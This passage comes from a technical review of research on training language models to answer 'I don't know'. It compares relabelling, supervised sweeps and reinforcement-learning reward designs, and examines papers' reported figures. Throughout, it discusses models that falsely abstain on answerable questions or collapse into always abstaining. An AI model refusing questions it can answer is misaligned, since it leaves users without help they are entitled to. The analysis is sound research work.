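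To measure it, they represented each question by the model's internal representation, a long list of numbers. They compared questions by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction, and counted how many "I don't know" questions had a similarity above 0.97 with a question whose answer was retained. These close pairs were common across the models and datasets they tried. The representation therefore gives only weak evidence about the label, and when the evidence is weak, as in the previous section, the share of unanswerable questions determines whether the model abstains.

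The other fault is that labels fixed before training go out of date as the model learns. Zhu and colleagues call this a dynamic conflict. To look for it, they briefly fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 1,000 questions that it already answered correctly, then retested it. The model's score rose on 69% of the MMLU questions where it had been below 0.5.

That figure overstates the number of false labels because it includes any improvement, and a question that goes from 0.10 to 0.11 is still beyond the model's knowledge. The effect was also much smaller on TriviaQA, where only 12% of the low-scoring questions improved after the same amount of training. Stale labels look like a serious problem for multiple-choice questions, where a small change in the model shifts probability among four options, and a smaller problem for facts the model must recall unaided.

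### Choosing the examples more carefully

To fix this, Zhu and colleagues propose CRaFT, which filters the training questions by the model's certainty as well as its correctness. For multiple-choice questions, certainty is the negative entropy of the probabilities over the options, which is highest when all the probability is on one option. For open-ended questions, it is the average similarity in meaning between the ten sampled answers. Certainty changes smoothly even when correctness can jump. The two questions in the example above get opposite labels, but they have exactly the same certainty if the remaining probability is all on a single wrong option.

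CRaFT starts with a short rehearsal run like the one just described and discards any missed question on which the model improved. It then keeps the correctly answered questions with the highest certainty and changes the target to "I don't know" for the missed questions with the lowest. This excludes questions of intermediate certainty, where most of the conflicts occur, and questions that the model gets confidently wrong. Leaving out confident mistakes is odd for a method meant to reduce hallucination, because users are least likely to question them.

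With this filtering, the error rate also no longer determines the balance. Zhu and colleagues chose a ratio of one answered question to four "I don't know" questions, an unanswerable share of 80%. Their counts for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MMLU don't quite fit this ratio. A training set of 5,000 would need 4,000 abstention examples, but only about 1,600 questions passed the rehearsal filter, so the actual unanswerable share may have been lower.

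Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *GRAIT*, select examples by their gradients instead. An example's gradient gives the direction in which the model's weights should move to reduce its error on that example. If two examples have gradients pointing the same way, training on one also helps with the other. GRAIT keeps the missed questions whose gradients agree best with the average for all missed questions, since these should teach abstention most efficiently. It then gives each one a weight in the training loss according to

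$$I(x) = g_x \cdot \left(\bar g_{\text{missed}} - \bar g_{\text{known}}\right)$$

where *g*ₓ is the gradient from training on question *x* with the target "I don't know", and the two averages are the same gradient taken over the questions that the model missed and over those it knew. A question gets a high weight if learning to abstain on it would encourage abstention on other missed questions without encouraging it on known ones. The weights average one, so they change which abstention examples count most and leave their total weight the same.

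Both papers score their results with the Truthful Helpfulness Score (THS). In the notation used earlier for the shares of correct and wrong answers, with a zero marking the starting model, it works out as

$$\text{THS} = T - F\,\frac{T_0}{F_0}$$

The starting model scores 0 on THS, as does a model that always abstains or one that decides by coin toss whether to answer. This makes THS harder to inflate than Rely, but THS also fixes the penalty for an error. Llama-3-8B-Instruct begins with 66.8% correct and 33.1% wrong on MMLU, so each wrong answer cancels about two correct ones. This is equivalent to a ternary reward with a penalty of λ = 2, which favours abstaining whenever the chance of being right is below 67%, the starting model's accuracy.

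The table shows the results for that model on MMLU. The second row is the untrained model with an added instruction to reply "I don't know" if it doesn't know the answer. The trained models received the same instruction. The last column, calculated for comparison, is a score in which each wrong answer cancels one correct answer.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | THS | Correct minus wrong |
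|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 66.8 | 33.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 33.7 |
| Untrained, told it may abstain | 50.0 | 17.0 | 33.0 | 15.6 | 33.0 |
| R-Tuning | 63.9 | 21.6 | 14.5 | 20.4 | 42.3 |
| CRaFT | 53.3 | 9.6 | 37.1 | 34.0 | 43.7 |
| GRAIT | 50.4 | 6.9 | 42.7 | 36.4 | 43.5 |

CRaFT scores far higher than R-Tuning on THS, and GRAIT scores slightly higher than CRaFT. The CRaFT and GRAIT models abstain more than R-Tuning's and answer fewer questions correctly, although both papers present their methods as cures for false abstention. Across two models and four tests, CRaFT gave fewer correct answers than plain relabelling in seven of the eight comparisons. Its improvement comes from making fewer errors, which fell from 21.6% to 9.6% here. A developer who values a correct answer gained as much as a wrong one avoided would rate the three methods almost equally. GRAIT has a clearer advantage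 on ARC-Challenge, where its THS is 34.3, compared with 21.4 for CRaFT and 12.2 for R-Tuning.

CRaFT's two filters both helped on MMLU, but one of them hurt on TriviaQA. With Llama-3 on MMLU, selecting by certainty alone raised the THS from 20.4 to 27.2, rehearsal alone raised it to 25.0, and the two together raised it to 34.0. On TriviaQA with the same model, selecting by certainty alone lowered the THS from 18.8 to 12.8. Nearly all of GRAIT's gain comes from how it chooses abstention examples. Without that selection, its THS on MMLU falls to 20.9, about the same as R-Tuning, while removing the weights lowers it by less than one point.

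The most useful result about balance comes from a smaller experiment in the GRAIT paper. Zhu and colleagues kept four abstention examples for every answered question and changed only which answered questions they included. When these were the questions the model knew best, it abstained on 42.7% of MMLU, with 6.9% errors. With a random selection of known questions, it abstained on 18.1%, with 20.5% errors, and with questions it only just knew, it abstained on 10.7%, with 25.3% errors. A training set with 80% "I don't know" targets could therefore produce either a cautious model or one that rarely abstained. Questions the model only just knows resemble the ones it misses, so training it to answer them probably teaches it to answer similar questions it doesn't know.

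How a developer updates the model also matters. For open-ended questions, the CRaFT and GRAIT experiments both trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on TriviaQA with R-Tuning and the same 80% share. The CRaFT experiments updated all of the model's weights, while the GRAIT experiments used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the originals unchanged. On Natural Questions, the fully tuned model abstained 57% of the time and the LoRA model never did. The learning rates also differed, so LoRA may not be the cause, but the share alone didn't determine the outcome.

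In the GRAIT experiments, abstention examples that strongly encouraged the model to abstain on questions it missed also tended to encourage it to abstain on questions it knew, with a correlation of 0.886. This may limit how much better example selection can help. Zhu and colleagues conclude that false abstention can be reduced but not eliminated in this kind of training.

### Sweeps of the share

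Long before chat models, developers had to decide how many no-answer examples to keep. In 2019, Alberti, Lee and Collins built a baseline for Natural Questions on BERT, an early language model from Google. Their system read long Wikipedia pages in overlapping windows, most of which did not contain the answer. Before training, they discarded most of the no-answer windows. If one window in 30 contains the answer, training on all of them makes 97% of the targets "no answer". Keeping one no-answer window in ten lowers this to 74%.

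Discarding examples this way distorts the probabilities that a model learns, as Elkan's second theorem describes. This does little harm when a system only ranks the windows of one page, because the distortion raises the odds for every window by the same factor and leaves their order unchanged. But a chat model must either answer or abstain, and the distortion can change which it does, so its developer has to find a workable share of "I don't know" targets by trial.

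In *FinRAG-12B*, Katerenchuk, Duboue and colleagues (2026) trained a banking assistant to answer customers' questions from passages retrieved by a search system, and to say "I don't know" if the passages are insufficient. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, and varied the proportion of unanswerable examples from 10% to 30% in steps of two percentage points. The model invented unsupported answers when there were too few of these examples, and refused questions that the passages did answer when there were too many. They chose 22%, and found that recall, the fraction of answerable questions that get an answer, dropped sharply beyond 26%.

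The final model abstained on 12.0% of 258 test questions from three financial institutions, compared with 4.3% for the original Gemma and 20.2% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Katerenchuk and colleagues describe this as a calibrated middle course, but they publish no results for the individual shares, so the 22% optimum and the drop beyond 26% are hard to assess.

The 22% figure is ambiguous. The training data contain 17,795 abstention examples and 80,853 others, so the abstention examples equal 22% of the others but 18% of the total. Training also had two stages, and all the abstention examples came in the second, where they made up 46% of the data. Anyone reproducing the method would need to know which of these proportions to match.

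A further experiment suggests that the order of training mattered more than the share. Katerenchuk and colleagues first trained the model to answer from passages and cite them, then introduced abstention in a second stage. The resulting model abstained on 13.2% of the test questions, and 56% of those abstentions were correct. When they instead mixed all the data in a single stage, the model abstained on 46.5% of the questions, and only 39% of those abstentions were correct. A model already trained to answer from passages is presumably better at detecting whether a passage is sufficient.

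If these percentages are accurate, they also cast doubt on the claim of calibration. The single-stage model must have abstained correctly on about 47 questions, so the test contained at least that many unanswerable ones. The two-stage model abstained correctly on about 19, so it answered more than half of the questions it should have declined. Because at least 18% of the test was unanswerable, GPT-4.1's 20.2% abstention rate is not by itself a sign of excessive caution.

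In a different setting, changing the share of training examples that ended in an abstention had almost no effect. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as a search agent, which looks up Wikipedia passages over several steps to answer questions that combine facts from different articles. They trained it to imitate 5,000 worked examples from a larger model, GPT-oss-120b. In some versions of the training set, some of the examples ended in an abstention.

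| Abstention examples | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 53.0 | 0.0 | 47.0 | 53.0 |
| 10% | 52.5 | 10.9 | 36.6 | 59.3 |
| 20% | 51.2 | 13.1 | 35.7 | 59.5 |
| 30% | 50.5 | 10.7 | 38.8 | 57.0 |

Tripling the share of abstention examples from 10% to 30% did not change how often the agent abstained. Zhang and colleagues see this as a failure of supervised training to teach the agent the limits of its ability. At 10%, wrong answers fell by 10.4 points and correct ones by only half a point, so the abstentions mostly replaced wrong answers. But the agent still answered wrongly more than a third of the time, and adding more abstention examples did not reduce this further. In the same study, mixing unanswerable questions into reinforcement learning had much larger effects, which the next section covers.

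### Why one model responded to the share and the other did not

No experiment compares the banking assistant and the search agent directly, but Bayes' rule offers one explanation for why they responded differently. Raising the share of abstention examples from 10% to 30% multiplies the prior odds of abstention by almost four, yet the search agent's behavior did not noticeably change. The banking model reportedly became much more cautious after an increase from 22% to 26%, which raises those odds by only a quarter. This would happen if the search agent had strong evidence in each case about whether to abstain and the banking model had weak evidence.

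The training data fit that account. The banking examples pair a customer's question with passages on the right topic that lack the necessary detail, so sufficient and insufficient passages look alike. A search agent's worked examples, by contrast, include the searches and their results. If abstentions usually follow a run of failed searches, the agent can learn to abstain after such a run, whatever the share of abstentions in training. Its abstention rate then depends on how often its own searches visibly fail. Most of its wrong answers may come from searches that appeared to succeed, and more abstention examples of the same kind would not correct those answers.

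The labels also came from a different source. R-Tuning assigns "I don't know" targets to questions that the model itself answered incorrectly. The search agent was trained on the abstentions of its teacher, a much larger model. A smaller model will fail on many questions that its teacher can answer, and the teacher's abstentions don't identify those questions.

The form of the target may have contributed too. The banking model's whole response to an insufficient passage is a short "I don't know". In the agent's examples, the abstention is a few words at the end of a long record of reasoning and searches, most of which looks the same whether or not the agent answers. Supervised training usually spreads its loss over all the words the model should produce, so abstentions that appear in 30% of examples may make up a very small share of what the agent learns from.

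Chance could also explain the small rise and fall in abstention between shares of 10% and 30%, since Zhang and colleagues report one result for each share and the three abstention rates differ by at most 2.4 points. Chance is a less likely explanation for the absence of any large increase.

### Easy unanswerable questions teach a shortcut

If the strength of the evidence matters this much, a developer might use unanswerable examples that are easy to recognise. But a model could learn whatever feature makes them easy, and that feature may be missing from the questions people ask.

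Retrieval systems provide the clearest case. Annotators for Natural Questions found no relevant passage for 50.5% of the original questions, which the dataset labels unanswerable. Because these questions come without a passage, a model can't learn from them to recognise an inadequate one. In 2022, Neeman and others therefore created unanswerable examples by pairing questions with random passages from elsewhere in the dataset. Models trained on these pairs correctly abstained on about 99% of test examples made the same way.

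Abdumalikov, Minervini and Kementchedjhieva (2024), in *Answerability in Retrieval-Augmented Open-Domain Question Answering*, suspected that the models had only learned to notice a change of topic. They trained T5-XL, an older Google model, on the same data, then tested it on passages they had ChatGPT write to discuss a question without answering it. For a question about who played King Joffrey in *Game of Thrones*, one passage praised the actor's performance but never named him. Other passages mentioned the answer in an unrelated context, such as the actor, Jack Gleeson, walking through Dublin.

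| Training data | Random passage | Passage about the question | Passage that mentions the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| With random passages | 98.0 | 1.1 | 68.1 |
| With SQuAD 2.0 questions added | 98.3 | 99.9 | 100.0 |

The figures are the percentages of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained. After training on random passages, it almost never recognised a passage that was relevant but insufficient, the kind a search system is most likely to return. The smaller T5-Large did no better, at 0.8%. Adding more random pairs would not have helped, because the rule "abstain if the passage is about something else" already fits all of them.

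The second row adds unanswerable questions from SQuAD 2.0, a reading test. People wrote these questions to closely match a passage that doesn't answer them. Abstention became nearly perfect on all three kinds of passage. But Abdumalikov and colleagues don't report these models' accuracy on answerable questions, and a model that always abstained would have scored 100% in every column. The results show that random passages teach the wrong lesson, but not that the improved model can still answer when it should.

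Their work also suggests that a model may have already learned the answer to a question that is "unanswerable" from the passage it is given. In another test, they gave a model that had not learned to abstain a passage that discussed both the question and the correct answer but did not connect the two. The model gave the correct answer 70.7% of the time. When they replaced that answer in the passage with a false one of the same type, the model gave the false answer 60.2% of the time. The difference suggests that it was relying partly on what it had already learned. An "I don't know" label on such a question teaches the model to withhold an answer that it may already have. That is sensible for a bank, whose rates and policies change, but it is a poor way to teach a model the limits of its own knowledge.

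The multiple-choice format can create a similar shortcut. If "I don't know" appears among the options only when it is the right choice, choosing it is correct in every training example that includes it. Training then does not push a model with little capacity to judge the questions themselves to learn anything more complicated. On a test that always offers the option, such a model would abstain on every question, largely regardless of the share of unanswerable questions in training.

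The solution is to include the option to abstain with both classes of question. CRaFT and GRAIT put the same instruction, to reply "I don't know" if the answer is unknown, before the questions the model should answer and those it should decline. The model then can't use the instruction to predict whether the target is an answer or "I don't know", and has to rely on the question.

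## Reinforcement learning on a mix of answerable and unanswerable questions

In supervised fine-tuning, an "I don't know" target teaches a model to abstain even if it would never abstain on its own. Reinforcement learning can only reward responses that the model produces. When developers label each training question as answerable or unanswerable and reward abstention only on the unanswerable ones, the result depends on the share of unanswerable questions, but also on how often the starting model abstains and how many of the answerable questions it can solve.

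### Turning maths problems into unanswerable ones

Shi and colleagues tried this design on competition maths. They had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite problems from DeepScaleR, a collection of 40,307 problems, to make them unanswerable. The model could delete a necessary condition, make a condition vague or impossible, refer to something the problem never mentions, or remove the question. It could also skip a problem, because some changes are too easy to spot. For example, changing 2:15 to 25:15 in a problem about clock hands leaves a solver nothing to reason about.

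Two of the researchers checked random samples of the rewritten problems and judged 86.93% of o3-mini's rewrites valid, compared with 66.78% of GPT-4o's. They agreed with each other moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.519 (0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement), so the 86.93% is uncertain.

About 13% of the "unanswerable" problems were therefore faulty, and some probably still had answers. One of the published examples is doubtful. It states that a clock's hands form an angle at 2:15 and asks for "the previous angle". The problem mentions no earlier angle, but a reader could take the phrase to mean the angle just mentioned, which is 22.5 degrees. If half of a training set consists of such rewrites, about 6.5% of its questions have a faulty label.

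Correct answers and correct abstentions earned a reward of 1, and everything else earned 0. Every problem, answerable or not, ended with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the answer was unknown, which encouraged the models to try abstaining.

Shi and colleagues trained four models with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which compares each reward with a second network's prediction instead of a group average. In separate runs, they replaced 0%, 1%, 10%, 30% or 50% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, so the 50% runs had half as many answerable problems as the 0% runs.

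### From 1% to 50% unanswerable problems

The table compares ordinary training with training in which 10% of the problems are unanswerable. Abstention is the average over three sets of unanswerable questions, and accuracy is the average over five sets of answerable maths problems, both calculated from the published results. All values are percentages.

| Model | Abstention, 0% share | Abstention, 10% share | Accuracy, 0% share | Accuracy, 10% share |
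|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 83 | 52.8 | 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 6 | 91 | 53.4 | 49.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0 | 75 | 33.8 | 31.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 5 | 13 | 49.4 | 47.2 |

Three of the models learned to abstain on most unanswerable questions and lost two to four points of accuracy. The smallest model learned very little at this share, abstaining on only 1% of the rewritten problems, but it still lost ten points on AMC 23, a set of 40 competition problems. False abstention is therefore an unlikely cause. The smaller number of answerable training problems may have contributed, and so may chance, since ten points is only four problems.

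Models abstained more when unanswerable problems made up a larger share of the training set. Qwen2.5-7B abstained on fewer than 20% of unanswerable questions at shares of 0% and 1%, about 80% at 10%, and 95% at 30% and 50%. Its accuracy on answerable problems fell from about 55% at a share of 0% to 45% at 50%. Llama reached 98% abstention at the 50% share, but its accuracy dropped from 36% to 25%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy stayed between 50% and 53% at every share. The 1.5B model abstained on about 15% of unanswerable questions at shares up to 10% and on 90% at 30%. Its accuracy was still about 49% at the 30% share but fell to 43% at 50%.

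None of these runs collapsed into always abstaining, even though half the training problems in some of them were unanswerable. If the training problems were as hard as the tests, the tipping share would have been about 35% for Qwen2.5-7B and 26% for Llama. The 50% runs were well above both figures, but the rewritten problems evidently contained enough evidence for the models to tell answerable from unanswerable problems most of the time.

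Shi and colleagues do not report false abstention separately. Their figures for answerable problems count only correct answers, so wrong answers and abstentions are counted the same way. After training with the 10% mix, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23% of the problems in the difficult OlympiadBench set, but the paper does not report how many of the other 77% it answered incorrectly and how many it declined to answer.

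The missing figures also limit what the results show about other subjects. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained on 99% of SelfAware, a set of factual questions that nobody can answer, although all its unanswerable training problems were mathematical. Shi and colleagues take this kind of transfer as a sign that the models had learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge. But a model that declined nearly every factual question would also score 99%, and the five answerable tests can't rule this out because they were all mathematical too. Abstention can spread to kinds of question absent from training, as it did in Llama after R-Tuning.

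### Why a model must already abstain sometimes

The two instruction-tuned models often reached their final abstention rates within 50 training steps, while Qwen2.5-7B took 100 to 150. The 1.5B model learned only when at least 30% of the training questions were unanswerable. These differences may arise because some models happen to abstain more often than others during training. A model that never abstains on an unanswerable question never receives the reward for doing so.

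With GRPO, a model learns nothing from an unanswerable question if no response in the group abstains, because all the responses earn zero. If the model abstains on such a question with probability *a*, the chance that a group of eight responses contains at least one abstention is 1 − (1 − *a*)⁸. This is 34% when *a* is 5%, but only 0.8% when *a* is 0.1%. Out of 1,000 unanswerable questions, the model would learn from about 337 in the first case and about eight in the second.

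Raising the share of unanswerable questions gives the model more chances to be rewarded for abstaining. Once it is, it abstains more often and learns from more of the questions, so learning can suddenly speed up. This may be why the 1.5B model changed abruptly between the 10% and 30% shares, though PPO's calculation differs from this one.

The search agent that Zhang and colleagues trained gives a more direct comparison. They used GRPO with a reward of 1 or 0 and made 0% to 30% of the training questions unanswerable. Some runs started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as released. Others began with a cold start, which was the supervised training on 5,000 worked examples described earlier, in the version without abstentions. The results are percentages averaged over three tests, with the wrong answers calculated from the other columns.

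| Start | Unanswerable share | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cold start | 0% | 47.2 | 0.5 | 52.3 | 47.4 |
| No cold start | 10% | 48.3 | 6.0 | 45.7 | 51.0 |
| No cold start | 20% | 42.5 | 29.3 | 28.2 | 57.8 |
| No cold start | 30% | 30.5 | 52.2 | 17.3 | 58.8 |
| Cold start | 0% | 54.4 | 0.2 | 45.4 | 54.5 |
| Cold start | 10% | 54.5 | 0.1 | 45.4 | 54.5 |
| Cold start | 20% | 55.1 | 0.4 | 44.5 | 55.3 |
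| Cold start | 30% | 55.7 | 1.8 | 42.5 | 56.7 |

Without a cold start, the 10% mix looks harmless because errors fell and accuracy rose slightly. The 20% mix removed many more errors but lowered accuracy by 4.7 points. Moving from 20% to 30% removed 12.0 points of correct answers and 10.9 points of wrong ones, so the additional abstentions did more harm than good. Even at 30%, the model was not abstaining at random. Its accuracy was 30.5%, but declining 52.2% of the questions at random would have lowered it to about 23%.

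After a cold start, the same mixes had almost no effect on abstention. The model's worked examples contained no abstentions, and it never abstained on the tests afterwards. If it never abstained during reinforcement learning either, there were no abstentions to reinforce. The released model abstains much more readily. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, it declined to answer about a third of NaturalQuestions, although it had no search tool.

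The cold start also made the model better at its task, and it answered more than half of the test questions correctly before reinforcement learning began. A model that has not yet learned to search will solve fewer of the answerable questions, so more of the reward it can get comes from abstaining. Zhang and colleagues changed both the model's ability and its readiness to abstain, so their comparison can't separate the two effects.

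The test questions have known answers, so the cold-started model's abstention rate of 1.8% does not prove that it failed to learn, although Zhang and colleagues describe it as overconfident and as ignoring the unanswerable questions. The reward gave the model no reason to abstain on answerable questions, even when it would get them wrong. A model that had learned to recognise unanswerable questions perfectly would also have abstained on almost none of the test questions.

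The content of a cold start matters more than whether there is one. *Abstain-R1* describes a small model, based on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, that learns to abstain and then explain what information is missing. Its cold start used about 4,600 examples, including abstentions with explanations. The model then went through reinforcement learning with GRPO on problems from Shi and colleagues' dataset, roughly 30% of them unanswerable. The table shows results, as percentages, on a test with both answerable and unanswerable questions.

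| Version | Correct on answerable | Abstained on answerable | Abstained on unanswerable | Abstained with correct explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 48.8 | 18.8 | 9.4 | 0.6 |
| Cold start only | 55.4 | 17.3 | 51.9 | 37.0 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 53.3 | 12.5 | 65.1 | 8.5 |
| Both | 57.2 | 20.4 | 68.1 | 55.1 |
| Both, without unanswerable questions | 67.5 | 0.5 | 4.4 | 3.1 |

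Without a cold start, reinforcement learning could teach this model to abstain but not to give correct explanations. This fits the model's initial behaviour. It already abstained sometimes, though twice as often on answerable questions as on unanswerable ones, so training had abstentions to reinforce. It almost never gave a correct explanation until the cold start supplied examples.

Prompting can also make abstention more common. When the prompt included five worked examples, one of them unanswerable, the untrained 3B model abstained on 59.2% of the unanswerable questions, up from 9.4% without them. It also abstained on 23.2% of the answerable questions, so the examples did not make it abstain reliably on the right ones.

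### Answerable questions that the model never solves

An answerable question can discourage abstention only if the model sometimes gets it right. If a correct response earns 1 and any other earns 0, a wrong answer and an abstention both earn 0 on an answerable question. In a group of five wrong answers and three abstentions, all eight advantages are zero, so GRPO doesn't make the abstentions less likely. On an unanswerable question, the three abstentions would each earn 1.

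Such unsolved questions can be very common. In *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, with no reward for abstaining. At the start, the model's sampled answers were all wrong on 57.5% of the problems and all right on 22.5%. In one run with groups of four responses, 54.75% of the 800 recorded groups were entirely wrong and 14.5% entirely right, so the model could learn from only about three groups in ten.

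The model could probably have solved many of the unsolved problems with more attempts. A problem that it solves 10% of the time has a 66% chance of producing four wrong answers in a row, but a 43% chance of producing eight. When Nie and colleagues increased the group size from four to eight, accuracy after the same number of training steps rose from 28.4% to 81.7%. The larger groups also used more computation, since the model wrote twice as many responses per problem.

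When the training set also contains unanswerable questions, the answerable ones that the model never solves create a hidden imbalance. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 questions are unanswerable and that the model never solves 60% of the 700 answerable ones. Those 420 questions give it no reason to prefer attempting an answer to abstaining. At most 300 questions can then push the model towards abstaining, and at most 280 can push it back. These are upper limits because the model learns nothing from a group of responses that all receive the same reward.

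If *s* is the unanswerable share and *v* is the fraction of answerable questions that the model never solves, the unanswerable share among the questions that can affect abstention is

$$s_{\text{effective}} = \frac{s}{s+(1-s)(1-v)}$$

In the example, a share of 30% becomes an effective share of 52%. With the same proportion of unsolved questions, 10% becomes 22% and 20% becomes 38%. These effective shares are rough estimates, not measurements, because some questions affect the model more than others. The tipping share also partly reflects unsolved questions, since they lower average accuracy.

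The model's behaviour on questions it hasn't yet solved depends on what it learns from the other questions. Hard answerable questions probably resemble unanswerable ones more than easy questions do, so abstention may spread to them, and the model earns no reward for correct answers that would counteract this. Declining a question that the model can't yet solve is not false abstention, and users may prefer it to a wrong answer. But when the model abstains during training, it misses attempts that might have led to its first correct answer. A search agent trained without a cold start would be especially vulnerable, because it solves few questions at first.

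GRPO's exact cancellation does not occur in PPO, which compares each reward with a predicted reward instead of the group's average. But when the reward is either 1 or 0, a wrong answer still earns no more than an abstention.

### Penalising abstention on answerable questions

One way to counter this imbalance is to give abstention a lower reward than a wrong answer on answerable questions. *Abstain-R1* uses rewards of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for an abstention on these questions. A group of wrong answers and abstentions then has unequal rewards, so GRPO makes the abstentions less likely. In the example above, all 700 answerable questions could help train the model not to abstain on such questions, including the 420 that it never solves.

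In *Abstain-R1*, the model trained with no penalty abstained on 36.2% of answerable questions and answered 46.1% correctly. A penalty of 1 reduced abstention to 20.4% and raised accuracy to 57.2%. A penalty of 0.5 had nearly the same effect, with 22.8% abstention and 57.1% accuracy. But the full penalty also reduced abstention on unanswerable questions, from 82.4% to 68.1%.

The penalty also encourages guessing on beyond-knowledge questions. A wrong guess earns a higher reward than "I don't know," so the model learns to guess whenever an answer appears to exist. That may suit a system meant to detect missing information, but a model meant to say when it doesn't know an answer should do the opposite.

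*Abstain-R1* gives the model 0.3 for abstaining on an unanswerable question and another 0.7 if it correctly identifies what is missing, as judged by a second language model. This makes a bare "I don't know" less attractive. Under Shi and colleagues' reward, a model that answers half of the answerable questions correctly should abstain once a question is more than 33% likely to be unanswerable. Under *Abstain-R1*'s reward, the threshold for the same model is 60% if the model's explanations are always correct and 83% if they are always wrong.

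In practice, the reward for explanations did little to limit abstention. Without it, the model abstained slightly less often, on 17.2% of answerable questions and 64.5% of unanswerable ones. It also abstained and explained correctly on fewer of the unanswerable questions, 50.2% compared with 55.1% with the reward.

*Abstain-R1* concludes that its method preserves performance on answerable questions, since accuracy rose from 48.8% in the starting model to 57.2%. But the version trained without unanswerable questions reached 67.5% and abstained on only 0.5% of answerable questions. Compared with that version, learning to abstain lowered accuracy by about ten points.

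### A harder task with a steeper trade-off

The harm can be greater when unanswerable questions are harder to recognise. *Omni-Persona* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested models on profiles of four people, each with a photograph, a voice recording and a short text. A query might show a face and ask a question about that person. The model must find the matching profile and answer from it, or abstain if the person is missing. The profiles include people with similar faces or voices, so a missing person is much harder to notice than a missing condition in a maths problem.

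Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, a small model that accepts text, images and sound, was trained with a method related to GRPO and no cold start. When the training data changed from only answerable questions to an equal mix of answerable and unanswerable ones, abstention on unanswerable questions rose from 0.6% to 63.0%. Correct responses to answerable questions fell from 43.0% to 24.3%, almost ten points below the untrained model. In the maths experiments, Qwen2.5-7B lost a smaller share of its accuracy and still abstained on 95% of unanswerable questions after training.

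Oh and colleagues prefer a ratio of 1:0.6, an unanswerable share of 37.5%, because it keeps accuracy close to that of the untrained model. The 1:1 ratio scored highest on their main measure, which combines correct answers and correct abstentions over all 750 test questions. But that measure is a poor guide to balance, because 359 of the test questions are unanswerable and a model that always abstains would score 47.9%, well above the 39.3% of the best existing model they tested.

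They also varied the rewards while keeping the ratio at 1:0.6. A correct answer always earned 1. The three rewards in the table are for abstaining on an unanswerable question, abstaining on an answerable one and answering an unanswerable one, and the results are percentages.

| Rewards | Correct on answerable | Abstained on answerable | Abstained on unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 34.0 | 25.1 | 39.6 |
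| +1, −1, −1 | 30.9 | 10.8 | 28.8 |
| +0.5, −0.5, −1 | 39.1 | 4.3 | 8.4 |
| +1, −0.5, −0.5 | 40.9 | 15.3 | 26.7 |

All three versions abstained less than the untrained model on both kinds of question, even though more than a third of the training questions were unanswerable. In the maths experiments, making 10% of the questions unanswerable was enough to raise abstention sharply in three models. One likely reason is that Oh and colleagues also rewarded the model for tasks that call for a definite response, such as picking out the matching profile. When they removed the profile-picking reward, abstention rose to 61.3% on unanswerable questions, but also to 39.1% on answerable ones. The share of unanswerable questions can therefore be hard to interpret unless the developer also reports which responses the rest of the training rewards.

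### Adding harder answerable examples

If a model abstains on difficult questions because they resemble unanswerable ones, a developer can add difficult but answerable questions to its training. Park, Cho and Lee (2026), in *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training*, did this for a system in which a searcher collects documents and a generator either answers from them or abstains. The generator earns a reward only for a correct answer when the documents are sufficient, and only for abstaining when they are not. The share of unanswerable questions therefore depends on how often the searcher fails to find sufficient documents, and changes as the searcher improves.

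Park and colleagues expected the generator to abstain too often, because abstaining is the easier way to earn a reward. To abstain correctly, it only has to detect that the documents are missing something, whereas to answer correctly it has to detect that they are sufficient and then find the right answer. To counter this, they added irrelevant or loosely related documents to sufficient sets and used the results as extra training examples, which they call hard positives. These sets still contain the answer, so the generator has to learn to answer despite the added documents.

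Without the hard positives in its training, the Qwen3-8B generator attempted substantially fewer of the questions it should have answered. Its average accuracy over seven tests fell from 47.2% to 44.6%, and it dropped on every test. Because abstention was switched off for these tests, the loss came from the generator becoming worse at finding answers in imperfect evidence, rather than from refusals.

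A simplified model in the same paper shows why such examples can be necessary. Each set of documents has a difficulty between 0 and 1, and the generator answers whenever the difficulty is below some threshold. Suppose all the sufficient sets in training have a difficulty of at most *b*, while some insufficient sets are harder. A threshold above *b* then gains no correct answers and loses rewards for abstaining, so the best threshold is *b* or lower. If training includes enough hard positives above *b*, and the generator can answer some of them, the best threshold moves above *b*. Adding more ordinary examples would not have this effect, because none of them would be harder than *b*.

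The experiment does not fully separate the effect of difficulty from that of balance, because hard positives are extra answerable examples and so also lower the unanswerable share. Adding the same number of uncluttered answerable examples instead would show how much of the improvement came from the change in balance. The GRAIT experiment with supervised fine-tuning kept the share fixed, and its harder answered examples made the model abstain much less but answer wrongly more often.

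## How a fixed reward for abstaining produces collapse

A model can learn to abstain on everything even when its training set contains no unanswerable questions. This can happen when the developer drops the labels and gives "I don't know" the same reward on every question, as the ternary reward of +1, 0 and −1 does. Every training question then has a known answer, and the questions the model gets wrong take the place of unanswerable ones. As with relabelling in supervised training, a weak model gets more questions wrong than a strong one, but here the number should fall as the model improves, as long as it keeps trying to answer them.

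### Which groups of responses teach abstention

Gao and colleagues looked for the cause of collapse in the groups of responses that GRPO compares. They first trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on NaturalQuestions with the ternary reward, and abstention rose quickly in the early steps while accuracy fell. They then sampled eight responses per question from that model and from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on NaturalQuestions and TriviaQA. They sorted the groups by whether they contained correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

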